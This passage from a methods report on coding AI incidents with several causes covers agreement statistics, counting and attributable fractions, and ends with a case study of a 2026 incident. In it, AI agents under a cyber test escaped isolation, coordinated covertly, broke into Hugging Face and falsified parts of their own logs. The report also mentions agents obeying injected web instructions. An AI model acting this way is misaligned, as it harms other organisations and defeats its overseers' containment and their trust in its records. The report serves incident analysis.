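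MASI drops sharply between the second and third rows because, in the third, each coder recorded a cause that the other rejected or overlooked. In the second row, B may have stopped adding labels earlier than A. Whether a missing label should be penalized less than a contradiction depends on how the labels will be used. If a regulator wants to count malfunctions, B's omission matters as much as a contradiction.

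### Krippendorff's alpha

Jaccard and MASI compare two sets of labels but do not correct for chance. *Krippendorff's alpha* does, and it also works with more than two coders or with missing labels. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it in terms of disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. For sets of labels, the disagreement between two coders is a distance, such as 1 minus Jaccard or 1 minus MASI. Suppose A and B code four incidents:

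| Incident | Coder A | Coder B | 1 − Jaccard | 1 − MASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Misuse, malfunction, deployment context | Misuse, deployment context | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| Fraud with a cloned voice | Misuse | Misuse | 0 | 0 |
| Car misreads a sign | Malfunction | Malfunction | 0 | 0 |
| Chatbot gives wrong medical advice | Malfunction, deployment context | Malfunction | 1/2 | 2/3 |

With MASI, the observed disagreement is the average of the last column, about 0.31. The expected disagreement is the average distance over all 28 possible pairs of the eight sets, regardless of which incident each set belongs to. This is about 0.72, so alpha is 1 − 0.31/0.72, or 0.58.

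With Jaccard, the same eight sets give an alpha of 0.68. If any difference between two sets counts as complete disagreement, alpha is only 0.42. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Krippendorff's usual thresholds of above 0.80 for firm conclusions and between 0.67 and 0.80 for tentative ones. A and B would therefore reach the tentative range with Jaccard but not with the other two distances. An analyst who tried all three and published the highest alpha could make the scheme look better than it is.

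Choosing a distance and interpreting the result are the main obstacles to using alpha for complicated labels, according to *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan, Alonso and Lease, 2022). For causes of incidents, the MASI distance is a reasonable default, because a coder who misses a cause usually disagrees less than one who substitutes another. Analysts should choose the distance before coding starts and publish a separate alpha for each label, since an average can hide a label that nobody applies consistently. In *The Reliability of Multi-Valued Coding of Data*, Krippendorff and Craggs (2016) developed a version of alpha for coders who can give an item several values. Drake's *Package {mvalpha}* (2026) provides free software for it.

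Four incidents are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for a real test. For small samples, Krippendorff (2006), in *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units*, recommends estimating alpha's uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, which means recalculating alpha on many random resamples of the data. Rare labels need extra care because a random sample may contain few examples of them. If competitive pressure appears in 5 per cent of incidents, a random sample of 100 will contain about five examples. Popchanovska and colleagues chose their 300 records so that each label appeared between 10 and 50 times, and where a label had fewer than 10 records available, they used all of them.

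When a record has one row per contributing factor, someone has to match the coders' rows before comparing them, because coder A's "approval step off" and coder B's "weak refund controls" may be the same factor. Jaccard or MASI can then measure whether the coders found the same factors, and kappa or alpha can measure whether they agreed on the actor and intention in the matched rows. Comparing only the matched rows would hide the most important disagreements, which are about whether a factor belongs in the record.

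### How well people agree about causes

Jiao and colleagues provide one of the few direct comparisons of coder agreement on causes and on harms. They collected 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, and two people independently coded each one after a pilot round. Before the coders discussed their differences, alpha on a random sample of 150 incidents was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the *failure mode*, the mechanism most directly implicated in the harm.

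The gap is small enough that chance could explain some of it. But the lower figure is at the bottom of the tentative range, and Jiao and colleagues treat every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional. That includes one of their main results, that harm to children occurs more often alongside misuse and failures of governance or deployment than alongside defects in the model. Their coders disagreed most about whether something broke a social norm or a governance rule, and about whether use was improper or malicious. Neither disagreement would lead a coder to record misuse as a model defect, so the broad result is probably more reliable than the exact counts.

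Some studies settle disagreements without measuring them. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) covers 202 privacy and ethical incidents and allows several causes for each. Each week, two researchers read the same reports independently, then met to resolve their differences and refine the categories. The description of the method includes no agreement coefficient. Discussion is a sensible way to develop new categories, and it probably corrected many mistakes. But the study also reports that 34 per cent of incidents had human causes, along with other percentages, and readers can't tell how different these might have been with another pair of researchers.

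The AI Incident Database lets researchers check later whether coders agreed when applying CSET's taxonomy, because it has separate sets of fields for individual annotators, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, as well as an agreed version. Many of these fields allow "maybe" as well as "yes" and "no". Any measure of agreement should therefore count "yes" against "maybe" as a smaller disagreement than "yes" against "no".

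Accident investigators have a similar problem, because most of the methods that Stanton and colleagues compared lack good evidence of reliability. A team that adapts HFACS for AI agents would need a new reliability test in any case, because the categories and the evidence would differ.

### Language models as coders

In the June 2026 pilot for the AI Incident Tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave its two reviewers the same raw reports and instructions as the eight models. The reviewers classified the ten incidents independently and then agreed on one label for each rating.

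The human reviewers' agreement was not very high. On a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, it was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act. All eight models comfortably exceeded the human baseline on the causal taxonomy. But that taxonomy has only three simple fields, and almost every incident has the same value for timing, so this result does not show that causes are generally easier to code than harms.

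The comparison also favours the models, because it measures them by their agreement with the consensus but measures the reviewers by their agreement with each other. Suppose that two reviewers give the same label in 70 of 100 cases and settle the other 30 by adopting each reviewer's label in 15. Each reviewer then matches the consensus in 85 cases. A model that matches it in 80 would beat the baseline of 70 but do worse than either reviewer.

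For the EU risk level, four models initially did worse than chance. The Initiative then improved the instructions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies. But the Initiative developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so this result may not hold for other incidents. The Initiative plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

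The tracker's lists of possible causes are closer to what a coder of compound harms needs, but they are still untested. According to the *June 2025 Update of AI Incident Tracker* (2025), the model also lists ambiguities and alternative interpretations for each incident. These notes could help people choose which records to review, if someone first checked that the model flags the cases on which people disagree.

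RiskNet's test was much larger. A language model proposed labels for 2,285 incidents, two experts reviewed each one, and a third resolved disagreements. The two experts' kappa was 0.74. Both may have started from the model's suggestion, which would make them agree more often than if they had labeled the incidents without it. Zhang and colleagues published only an overall kappa, so it is unclear whether the experts agreed as well on intent as on the kind of risk.

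They then trained models on four-fifths of these incidents and tested them on the rest. The model they used to label the full dataset was highly accurate on timing, but its F1 score for timing was 0.34. If that score gives each category equal weight, the model probably found very few of the pre-deployment incidents. Its F1 scores for entity and intent were a little over 0.5. The test used summaries of up to five news reports, so it could not reveal causes that journalists had missed. Each incident had a single causal tag, so the test also could not show whether the model found several causes.

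Popchanovska and colleagues did test a model on several labels at once. Their two annotators had a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.68, roughly the same as coders A and B. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 0.78 with one annotator and 0.83 with the other, and neither annotator had seen the model's labels. The model may have made fewer random slips than the people. But the labels in this study described responses to incidents, and an announced lawsuit is usually easier to identify from a news story than the cause of a failure.

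That test had two other limits. The annotators and the model saw only the category names, not the definitions, so the test measured whether they understood the names in the same way. They also worked from actions that the model had already extracted from the articles. In a separate check of this extraction on 100 articles, a different language model judged 87 per cent of the extracted statements faithful to the source.

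Some projects compare a model's answers with its own earlier answers or with those of other models. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), researchers had a model classify each incident three times and kept the categories it chose at least twice. This removes some random variation, but it wouldn't catch a model that always mistakes fraud for malfunction. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) combines votes from three different models on 6,639 incidents. Different models can still make the same mistake, especially if a news report is misleading. Their disagreements are more informative, because human reviewers can use them to find the ambiguous cases.

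### What low agreement can mean

Coder B left out malfunction, perhaps because the two coders understood the rules differently, had different evidence, or disagreed about what a malfunction is. Each of these problems needs a different fix, so the coders should explain their labels before anyone changes the codebook.

Perhaps the codebook doesn't specify whether a jailbroken model has malfunctioned. The team then needs a clearer definition and a worked example, followed by a new test on incidents that the coders have not discussed. Revising a codebook can raise agreement considerably. In *HarmPot* (2024), a project on social media posts that might lead to offline harm, three annotators first reached an agreement of only 0.25. Agreement rose to 0.53 after the researchers merged overlapping categories, added others and clarified the guidelines. But merging misuse and malfunction into a single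 category would end the disagreement between A and B by removing the distinction that the record was meant to preserve.

B might instead have read only a news story, while A had the chat log. No definition would fix that. Both coders need the log, and if nobody can get it, they should enter "unknown" for malfunction. To test whether missing evidence caused a disagreement, researchers can give both coders the missing document and see whether their labels converge. If two coders without the log both guess "malfunction", they will agree, and their guess will look like a finding in the database.

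Both coders may also know the rules and the facts and still disagree. A considers the false refunds a malfunction because the supplier did not want the model to pay them. B replies that every supplier knows some jailbreaks will work, so the model behaved as expected. The team can adopt a convention for its statistics, but should describe it as a convention and keep both coders' labels. The *HarmPot* researchers decided not to push for more agreement on their highly subjective task and planned to publish each annotator's labels separately.

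Sometimes a coder is tired or careless. Having the same person code a few incidents again some weeks later will usually reveal this, because their new labels will differ from their earlier ones.

### High agreement on a forced label

If a codebook allows only one cause and always gives misuse priority, A and B will agree on the refund agent even though their full lists of causes differ.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a kappa of 1.00 for a scheme that sorts failures of AI systems into six classes. An engineer at Meta labelled 20 incidents without seeing the author's labels and chose the same class every time. The engineer also flagged four as ambiguous. In two of these, a model had invented legal advice or citations, which fitted both the class for model errors and the class for legal consequences. The paper treats the matching labels as strong evidence that the scheme is clear enough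 for experts to use consistently. The labels are also evidence that the two coders shared a sense of which class to choose when more than one fitted, but they do not show that the class they passed over was irrelevant.

Jiao and colleagues describe a case where a contributing cause may matter more than the primary one. An AI system at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The study codes the system's unreliability as the primary failure mode. It codes the lack of human confirmation before the armed response only as a contributing failure, which its statistics leave out. Yet Jiao and colleagues call the model's error ordinary and attribute the severity to the procedure around it. Two coders could agree completely on "unreliable system" and lead a reader to focus on improving the detector, when a phone call to check the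 image might have prevented the arrest.

A team that needs a single label can test whether its precedence rule hides disagreement by having coders list every cause before they apply the rule, then measuring agreement on both the lists and the final labels. If alpha is 0.55 for the lists and 0.95 for the labels, most of the agreement comes from the rule, and the coders still disagree about the causes.

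## Counting incidents that have several causes

Of the 100 invented incidents, 40 involved only misuse, 25 only malfunction and 35 both, and the total for each category depended heavily on the precedence rule. Records with several labels don't need a precedence rule, but there is still more than one way to count them.

### Any-mention and fractional counts

An *any-mention count* includes an incident under each of its causes. Misuse then has 75 incidents (40 + 35) and malfunction has 60 (25 + 35). These add up to 135 because the 35 mixed incidents appear twice. A *fractional count* divides each incident equally among its causes, so a mixed incident adds half to misuse and half to malfunction. Misuse then has 57.5 and malfunction has 42.5, which add up to 100.

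| Question | Count to use | Misuse | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many incidents involved this cause? | Any mention | 75 | 60 |
| How many involved only this cause? | Single cause | 40 | 25 |
| How can 100 incidents be shared out without counting any twice? | Fractional | 57.5 | 42.5 |

The any-mention count is best for most purposes. A team deciding whether to work on misuse needs to know that misuse contributed to 75 incidents. The fractional count is useful for a pie chart or for splitting a budget, but it depends on how finely the coders divide their categories. If they replace "malfunction" with two labels, "wrong output" and "failed refusal", and both apply to every mixed incident, misuse gets a third of each mixed incident instead of half. Its total then falls from 57.5 to 51.7, although the incidents are the same.

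Better investigation can also reduce a cause's share of an incident. A coder with only a news story about the refund agent might record misuse and malfunction, giving misuse half of the incident. With the retailer's logs and minutes, the coder would add deployment context and competitive pressure, and misuse's share would drop to a quarter. In an any-mention count, the incident adds one to misuse in both cases. It also adds only one to deployment context, even though the approval step and the mailbox have separate rows.

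With two causes, it is clearest to publish all three groups (40, 25 and 35), because readers can work out every other total from them. With more causes, a table that counts each incident once under every cause it mentions needs a note that the percentages add up to more than 100.

### Shares of labels and shares of records

The study of responses to AI incidents by Popchanovska and colleagues, first released in March 2026 as *When AI Fails, What Works?*, applied 23,994 labels from a list of 32 to 6,893 records, or about 3.5 labels per record. Dividing a label's count by the number of records therefore gives a figure about 3.5 times as large as dividing it by the total number of labels. These labels describe responses, not causes, but the choice of denominator affects counts of causes in the same way.

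The most common label, for investigating the incident, appears 2,250 times. That is 9 per cent of all labels but 33 per cent of all records. News reports mention an investigation in about a third of these cases, but someone who saw only the 9 per cent might think that organisations seldom announce one.

The study also added nine labels to an existing list of 23. Across the three databases it used, the new labels make up 37 to 42 per cent of all labels assigned, but 77 to 81 per cent of records have at least one of them. Popchanovska and colleagues report both figures. A chart that shows only one should state whether its percentages are of labels or of incidents.

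### Pairs of causes

A list of the most frequent pairs will mostly contain labels that are frequent anyway. To find out whether two labels occur together more often than that would explain, an analyst can compare the observed count with an expected one:

expected count = (incidents with label A × incidents with label B) / all incidents

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) classifies 199 incidents involving AI agents by setting and root cause. In the largest group, with 27 incidents, a coding agent followed an untrusted instruction, such as a command hidden in a web page. That is close to the 27.6 incidents expected if the two were unrelated, since 67 of the 199 incidents involved coding agents and 82 involved untrusted instructions.

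| Setting and cause | Observed | Expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, untrusted instruction | 27 | 27.6 | 1.0 |
| Coding agent, wrong target (such as the wrong database) | 21 | 8.4 | 2.5 |
| AI company's own evaluation, agent exceeds its task | 21 | 4.1 | 5.2 |

The same formula works for two causes, but incident data can make the result misleading. For the 100 invented incidents, the expected number with both causes is 75 × 60 / 100, or 45, but the actual number is 35, so misuse and malfunction seem negatively associated. This happens because every incident in the set has at least one of the two causes, so any incident without misuse must have a malfunction. If the analyst adds 100 incidents with neither cause, the expected number falls to 22.5 (75 × 60 / 200), and the same 35 incidents now suggest a positive association. A limit on labels per record can also make causes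 seem negatively associated, because one label may replace another.

Some pairs of labels can also appear to be associated by chance. Thirty-two labels form 496 pairs, and even if none were associated, about 25 would pass the usual 5 per cent significance test. Analysts should therefore choose which pairs to test before looking at the data, or correct for the number of tests.

Even a real association doesn't show that one cause leads to the other. Missing approval steps and unread alerts might often occur together because rushed launches produce both. If so, the association should mostly disappear when the analyst looks at rushed and unhurried launches separately.

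### Why shares of preventable harm can exceed 100 per cent

Counting labels shows how often a cause was present, but not how many incidents removing it would prevent. Epidemiologists have a model for this, which Kenneth Rothman introduced in 1976. In it, a *sufficient cause* is a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces a disease, and each condition in the set is a *component cause*. A minimal cut set in a fault tree has the same structure. Rothman and Greenland (2005) explain in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* that a disease can have several sufficient causes, and that blocking any component of a sufficient cause prevents that cause from producing the disease.

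Suppose that fraud occurs at these rates per 1,000 deployments of refund agents:

| | Approval step in place | Approval step missing |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak attempts | 1 | 2 |
| Jailbreak attempts | 2 | 10 |

Where both factors are present, stopping the jailbreak attempts would prevent 8 of the 10 incidents. Restoring the approval step would also prevent 8. By this measure, each factor accounts for 80 per cent of the incidents, and the two shares add up to 160 per cent. Removing both would prevent only 9, because one incident would happen anyway.

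The simplest explanation of the 10 incidents is that seven required both the jailbreak attempts and the missing approval step, one required only the jailbreak attempts, one required only the missing approval step, and one had other causes. Stopping the jailbreak attempts would prevent eight incidents, and so would adding the approval step. Seven incidents are in both groups, so adding the two 80% shares counts them twice.

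One case of cancer can have several causes, so the sum of the shares attributed to each cause has no upper limit. Rothman and Greenland use this point to correct an objection to an estimate from the 1970s. Scientists at the US National Institutes of Health had estimated that work exposures might cause up to 40 per cent of cancers. Critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40 per cent was left. A retailer would make the same mistake if it found that jailbreaks accounted for 80 per cent of its fraud and concluded that failures in its own safeguards could account for at most 20 per cent.

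Which cause looks important also depends on which causes vary between the cases being compared. Rothman and Greenland give the example of yellow shanks, a trait that chickens develop if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds will think the trait is genetic, while a farmer who gives different feeds to one susceptible breed will blame the feed. Similarly, a company that runs several models with the same permissions will tend to blame the model for an incident, and one that runs a single model with different permissions will tend to blame the permissions.

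The count of seven joint incidents is less certain than the count of eight preventable ones. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) shows that different mixes of cases can produce the same rates. Of every 1,000 deployments, one might suffer fraud if either factor were present, and eight only if both were. All four rates in the table would stay the same, and each repair would still prevent eight incidents.

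Incident databases can't show how often a given factor leads to harm, because they leave out the deployments in which nothing went wrong. If 80 per cent of reports of fraud involving refund agents mention a missing approval step, that may only mean that 80 per cent of all refund agents lack one.

Experiments can supply some of the missing figures. Wang and colleagues tested agents in offline reconstructions of 96 agent incidents, each with the hazard that the original report blamed. Nearly all the reconstructions also had control versions without the hazard. Agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 runs with the hazard and in 1 of 549 control runs, so removing the hazard would have prevented almost all the harm. But the model did no harm in the other 293 runs with a hazard, and better decisions by the model could have prevented the same harm. The hazard and the model could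 therefore each have a share close to 100 per cent.

### Splitting the joint incidents

To make the shares add up to 100 per cent, people have to decide how to credit the incidents that needed both factors. Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, describe removing the factors one after another and crediting each with the further reduction. If the retailer restores the approval step first, that prevents eight incidents, and stopping the jailbreak attempts then prevents one more. If it stops the jailbreak attempts first, that prevents eight, and restoring the approval step prevents one more.

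Averaging over every possible order gives the *Shapley split*, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. Each factor gets (8 + 1) / 2, or 4.5 of the 9 excess incidents.

| Method | Jailbreak attempts | Missing approval | Both together | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one factor at a time | 8 | 8 | | |
| Restore approval, then stop jailbreaks | 1 | 8 | | 1 |
| Stop jailbreaks, then restore approval | 8 | 1 | | 1 |
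| Shapley split | 4.5 | 4.5 | | 1 |
| One share for each combination | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

The Shapley split assumes that every order of removal deserves equal weight, so here it divides the seven joint incidents equally, although none of them would have happened without both factors. The 4.5 therefore reflects a convention for sharing credit and doesn't predict how many incidents a repair would prevent. The retailer can't stop customers from attempting jailbreaks, but it can restore the approval step, which would prevent eight incidents. The fractional count of mixed incidents relies on the same convention, because it gives half an incident to each cause even when both were necessary.

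The simple calculation also assumes that removing one factor leaves the others unchanged. Ferguson and colleagues point out that a better diet also lowers blood pressure, so treating blood pressure afterwards prevents fewer strokes. A later launch date might similarly lead staff to keep the approval step on. Their method uses a causal graph to allow for such effects. Ten factors can be removed in more than 3.6 million orders, so they average over a random sample of at least 1,000. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, instead divide the total according to one causal order.

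The last row of the table follows the approach of *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, which gives each class of sufficient causes its own share. This row is the most informative for a report on compound harms because it shows that most of the incidents required both factors. It requires the assumption that no deployment would have failed with either factor alone.

Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, cites the statistician Oscar Kempthorne's argument that dividing up causation is meaningless when several factors produce an outcome together. Levine accepts that the preventable share of a disease can be meaningful, but only for a specified intervention. Reducing obesity through diet, for instance, would affect deaths differently from reducing it through liposuction. "Restoring the approval step" is ambiguous in the same way.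 It could mean a trained person checking each large refund or an overworked one clicking "approve" 300 times a day, and the second might prevent very little.

Broad categories make the problem worse. Levine notes that being older than 15 could "account for" 100 per cent of breast cancer. Similarly, "deployment context" could account for almost every AI incident without helping anyone choose a repair. A claim about preventable harm should therefore name the repair, such as requiring a trained person to approve every large refund.

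### How often AI incidents have several causes

Published data on incidents with several causes are scarce, and Sidhu and colleagues describe incident analysis in AI safety as still "nascent". Many datasets can't be used to count combinations of causes because their coding rules keep only one cause per incident. When a report names several, Wang and colleagues record the one closest to the agent's decision, so deleting the wrong database counts as "wrong target" even if the user's instructions were unclear. Paul and Nandy put each failure in one category, and Zhang and colleagues give each incident one causal tag.

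Pittaras and McGregor allow several causes per incident, but only technical ones, and coders have to infer them because outsiders seldom know the exact causes. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), two researchers assigned one or more failure categories to each of the 874 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025. Researchers could use such labels to count how often failures occur together, but not how often they combined to cause the harm.

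Robot accidents provide some evidence about how failures combine. *AUDITA* (2026) sorts 42 entries from public accident records and studies by causal pattern, and six have mixed failures. In every case with several failures, the harm required the combination. These cases resemble the seven joint incidents in the refund example more than the message with two jailbreaks, either of which would have worked alone.

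Six out of 42 is 14 per cent, but this is a poor estimate of how common compound harms are. Some of the entries are studies that cover many accidents. Another 11 are classified as a missing safeguard, such as a guard that someone had bypassed, and a missing safeguard usually hurts someone only when something else happens too.

### Causes that reporters can see

Databases built from news reports contain only the causes that journalists discovered. Suppose that reports on the 100 invented incidents always reveal misuse but reveal a malfunction only 60 per cent of the time. The database would then record 21 of the 35 mixed incidents correctly and list the other 14 as misuse alone. It would include 15 of the 25 incidents that involved only a malfunction and omit the other 10.

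| | All 100 incidents | The 90 in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Any misuse | 75 (75%) | 75 (83%) |
| Any malfunction | 60 (60%) | 36 (40%) |
| Both | 35 (35%) | 21 (23%) |

If journalists also missed some of the misuse, the recorded number of mixed incidents would fall further, because an incident counts as mixed only if its record includes both causes.

The source of the reports can matter even more. In the data that Wang and colleagues collected, attackers were involved in 55 per cent of all 199 incidents, but in only 10 of the 72 (14 per cent) that caused harm in the real world. Of the 89 demonstrations by researchers on real products, 88 involved an attacker. Security researchers mostly find attacks because they look for them. However, the real-world figure may be too low, because a company will notice that an agent has deleted its database but may never learn that a hidden instruction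 made the agent leak data.

Popchanovska and colleagues warn of a similar bias in their data on responses. Lawsuits and regulators' orders are public, but companies seldom publish details of engineering fixes. Denial and avoidance make up only about 1 per cent of the labels, probably an underestimate because a company's silence rarely produces an article. Competitive pressure may also go unreported, so its near absence from incident databases is weak evidence that it seldom matters.

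Duplicate records can also distort the counts. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the OECD's incident monitor processes news in four-day windows, so later articles about an incident can create new entries. When Zhang and colleagues tested their own software for grouping articles, it produced 476 groups from 351 known incidents. Popchanovska and colleagues took one article per entry but did not remove duplicates of incidents that appeared in more than one of their three databases. Duplicates probably make harms with several causes look more common, because journalists investigate causes most thoroughly in the incidents that get the most coverage.

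The same framework argues that AI harms are so underreported that even a database with duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most of them. That may be right for the number of incidents, but it does not apply to percentages, because a cause's share can be too high or too low depending on which other causes are missing.

Analysts can show some of this uncertainty if coders have recorded whether anyone looked for each cause. Suppose that, in 100 incidents, coders mark competitive pressure as "present" in 5, "none found" in 15, and "unknown" or "not examined" in 80. That is 25 per cent of the 20 incidents with enough evidence, but the other 80 may differ because investigators tend to look hardest at serious cases. Across all 100, the share could be anywhere from 5 to 85 per cent. Publishing only the 5 per cent figure would wrongly imply that someone had ruled out competitive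 pressure in the other 80.

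## Two incidents of 2026 coded from start to finish

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to, and there was no human attacker. Three detailed investigations cover the incident. In October, patient and deceptive thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and hijacked one of the company's AI tools in the process. A coder has to work mostly from news reports to classify this second incident.

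### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden data, the "flag", as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. As KQED puts it, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research examined what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI gave its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report published the same day.

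| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal service | OpenAI |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices some of this activity | OpenAI |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | OpenAI |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the internal service; OpenAI repairs it and resumes its cyber evaluations | OpenAI |
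| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again | OpenAI |
| 10–13 July | Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials and break into the company's systems | OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI-powered attack has breached its systems | PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* |
| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents; it connects them to the break-in and says so publicly | OpenAI |

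The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were involved.

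The harm to code is the break-in by AI agents under test at another company, Hugging Face, from 10 to 13 July. The agents went on attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, but OpenAI states that this did not contribute to the break-in, so it is a separate harm with many of the same causes. The hazard existed well before either harm. In May, agents in other training runs had twice used strangers' exposed Hugging Face credentials, once to look for a file and once to create a repository. OpenAI has no evidence that the second episode was connected to the July attack, but both May episodes were warnings about the same behaviour towards the same company.

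A coder who labelled the incident on 16 July would probably have chosen misuse. According to Cyber Daily, Hugging Face had said the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting, and most readers would have pictured a criminal behind the agent. Five days later, OpenAI's announcement showed that this label was wrong. An incident record therefore needs a date for each label as well as for each event.

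### Nine factors at Hugging Face

| No. | Factor | Actor | Deliberate act? | Harm intended? | When | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents attack Hugging Face | AI agents | Yes | No sign of it | 10–13 July | Transcripts, server records | High |
| 2 | Training for persistence and teamwork | OpenAI's researchers | Yes | No | Before July | OpenAI's account | Medium |
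| 3 | Training rewards some cheating | OpenAI's researchers | No | No | May–June | OpenAI's later review of training runs | Medium |
| 4 | Test includes tasks that may have no solution | Test's developers, OpenAI | No | No | From 7 July | Test results, message board | High |
| 5 | Test runs with reduced safeguards | OpenAI's staff | Yes | No | From 7 July | OpenAI's account and later experiment | High |
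| 6 | No monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | OpenAI's staff | Unknown | No | From 7 July | OpenAI's account and later experiment | Medium |
| 7 | Isolation depends on software with undiscovered flaws | OpenAI, software supplier | No | No | Before July | Technical report | High |
| 8 | Staff let testing continue after warnings | OpenAI's staff | Yes | No | 27 June, 7 July | Technical report | Medium |
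| 9 | Exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, its users | No | No | Before 10 July | Technical report | High |

The first row is the hardest to code for intent. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal answers, while OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test, not to damage Hugging Face. In the Google DeepMind scheme of Shah and colleagues, the attack is still closer to misalignment than to a mistake, because one agent wrote in its reasoning that it was "arguably unauthorized" and then considered the goal anyway. Other agents refused to take part, one because the attack was "clearly unethical".

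Timing is also hard to code. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, but the tested version had fewer safeguards than the one customers used. If the timing field allows only "before deployment" or "after deployment", the first model is easy to code, but it is unclear which option fits GPT-5.6 Sol.

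The evidence for the first row is unusually good but has limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. These were so numerous and long that AI agents had to do much of the reading, and those agents were often unreliable. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified some of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. A log written by the system under investigation is weaker evidence than the payment records in the refund-agent case.

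METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Its investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's response, so rows 2, 3 and 8 rest mainly on what OpenAI has chosen to publish about itself.

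The two training rows have only medium confidence for another reason: the link from training to the attack is plausible, but it remains an inference until someone investigates it independently. OpenAI found that attempts to probe test infrastructure became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and says that rewarding them "may have contributed" to the later attack. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether misbehaviour like this can be traced to particular training runs, and whether a developer's planned repairs would reliably address the root causes.

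### What would have prevented it

| Factor removed | Probable result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' attack (1) | No break-in | None needed |
| Training for persistence, rewards for cheating (2, 3) | Unknown | No comparison with a model trained differently |
| Tasks that may have no solution (4) | No break-in, or a much smaller one | 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were ones no model had ever solved |
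| Reduced safeguards (5) | Far fewer agents would have attacked | OpenAI's later experiment |
| Lack of monitoring (6) | More than a day's warning | OpenAI's later experiment; assumes that staff would have acted |
| Flaws in the isolation (7) | No break-in | Assumes no other way out |
| Decision to continue testing (8) | No break-in that week | Later safety depends on what OpenAI would have repaired |
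| Weaknesses at Hugging Face (9) | No break-in there, but perhaps one elsewhere | Agents also took over a customer's application on another platform |

The figure for unsolved tasks is high, given that they made up only 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22 per cent). Some overrepresentation is expected, because an agent that had solved its task had less reason to ask others for help. But METR also found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, which supports the causal link.

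After the incident, OpenAI built a new evaluation to test the effect of safeguards. With ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is strong evidence for row 5, but it does not mean that another incident is a hundred times less likely, because the test launched tens of thousands of agents. If each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an attack, about 20 will do so. If the chance falls to 1 in 100,000, the expected number falls to 0.2, but the chance that at least one agent starts an attack is still about 18 per cent. This calculation assumes that the agents act independently, which they did not do in July.

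OpenAI also can't keep every safeguard on. It reduces them in these tests to measure what a model can do at its most dangerous, which would be hard to learn from a model that refuses to hack. Improving the isolation and the monitoring would be more useful.

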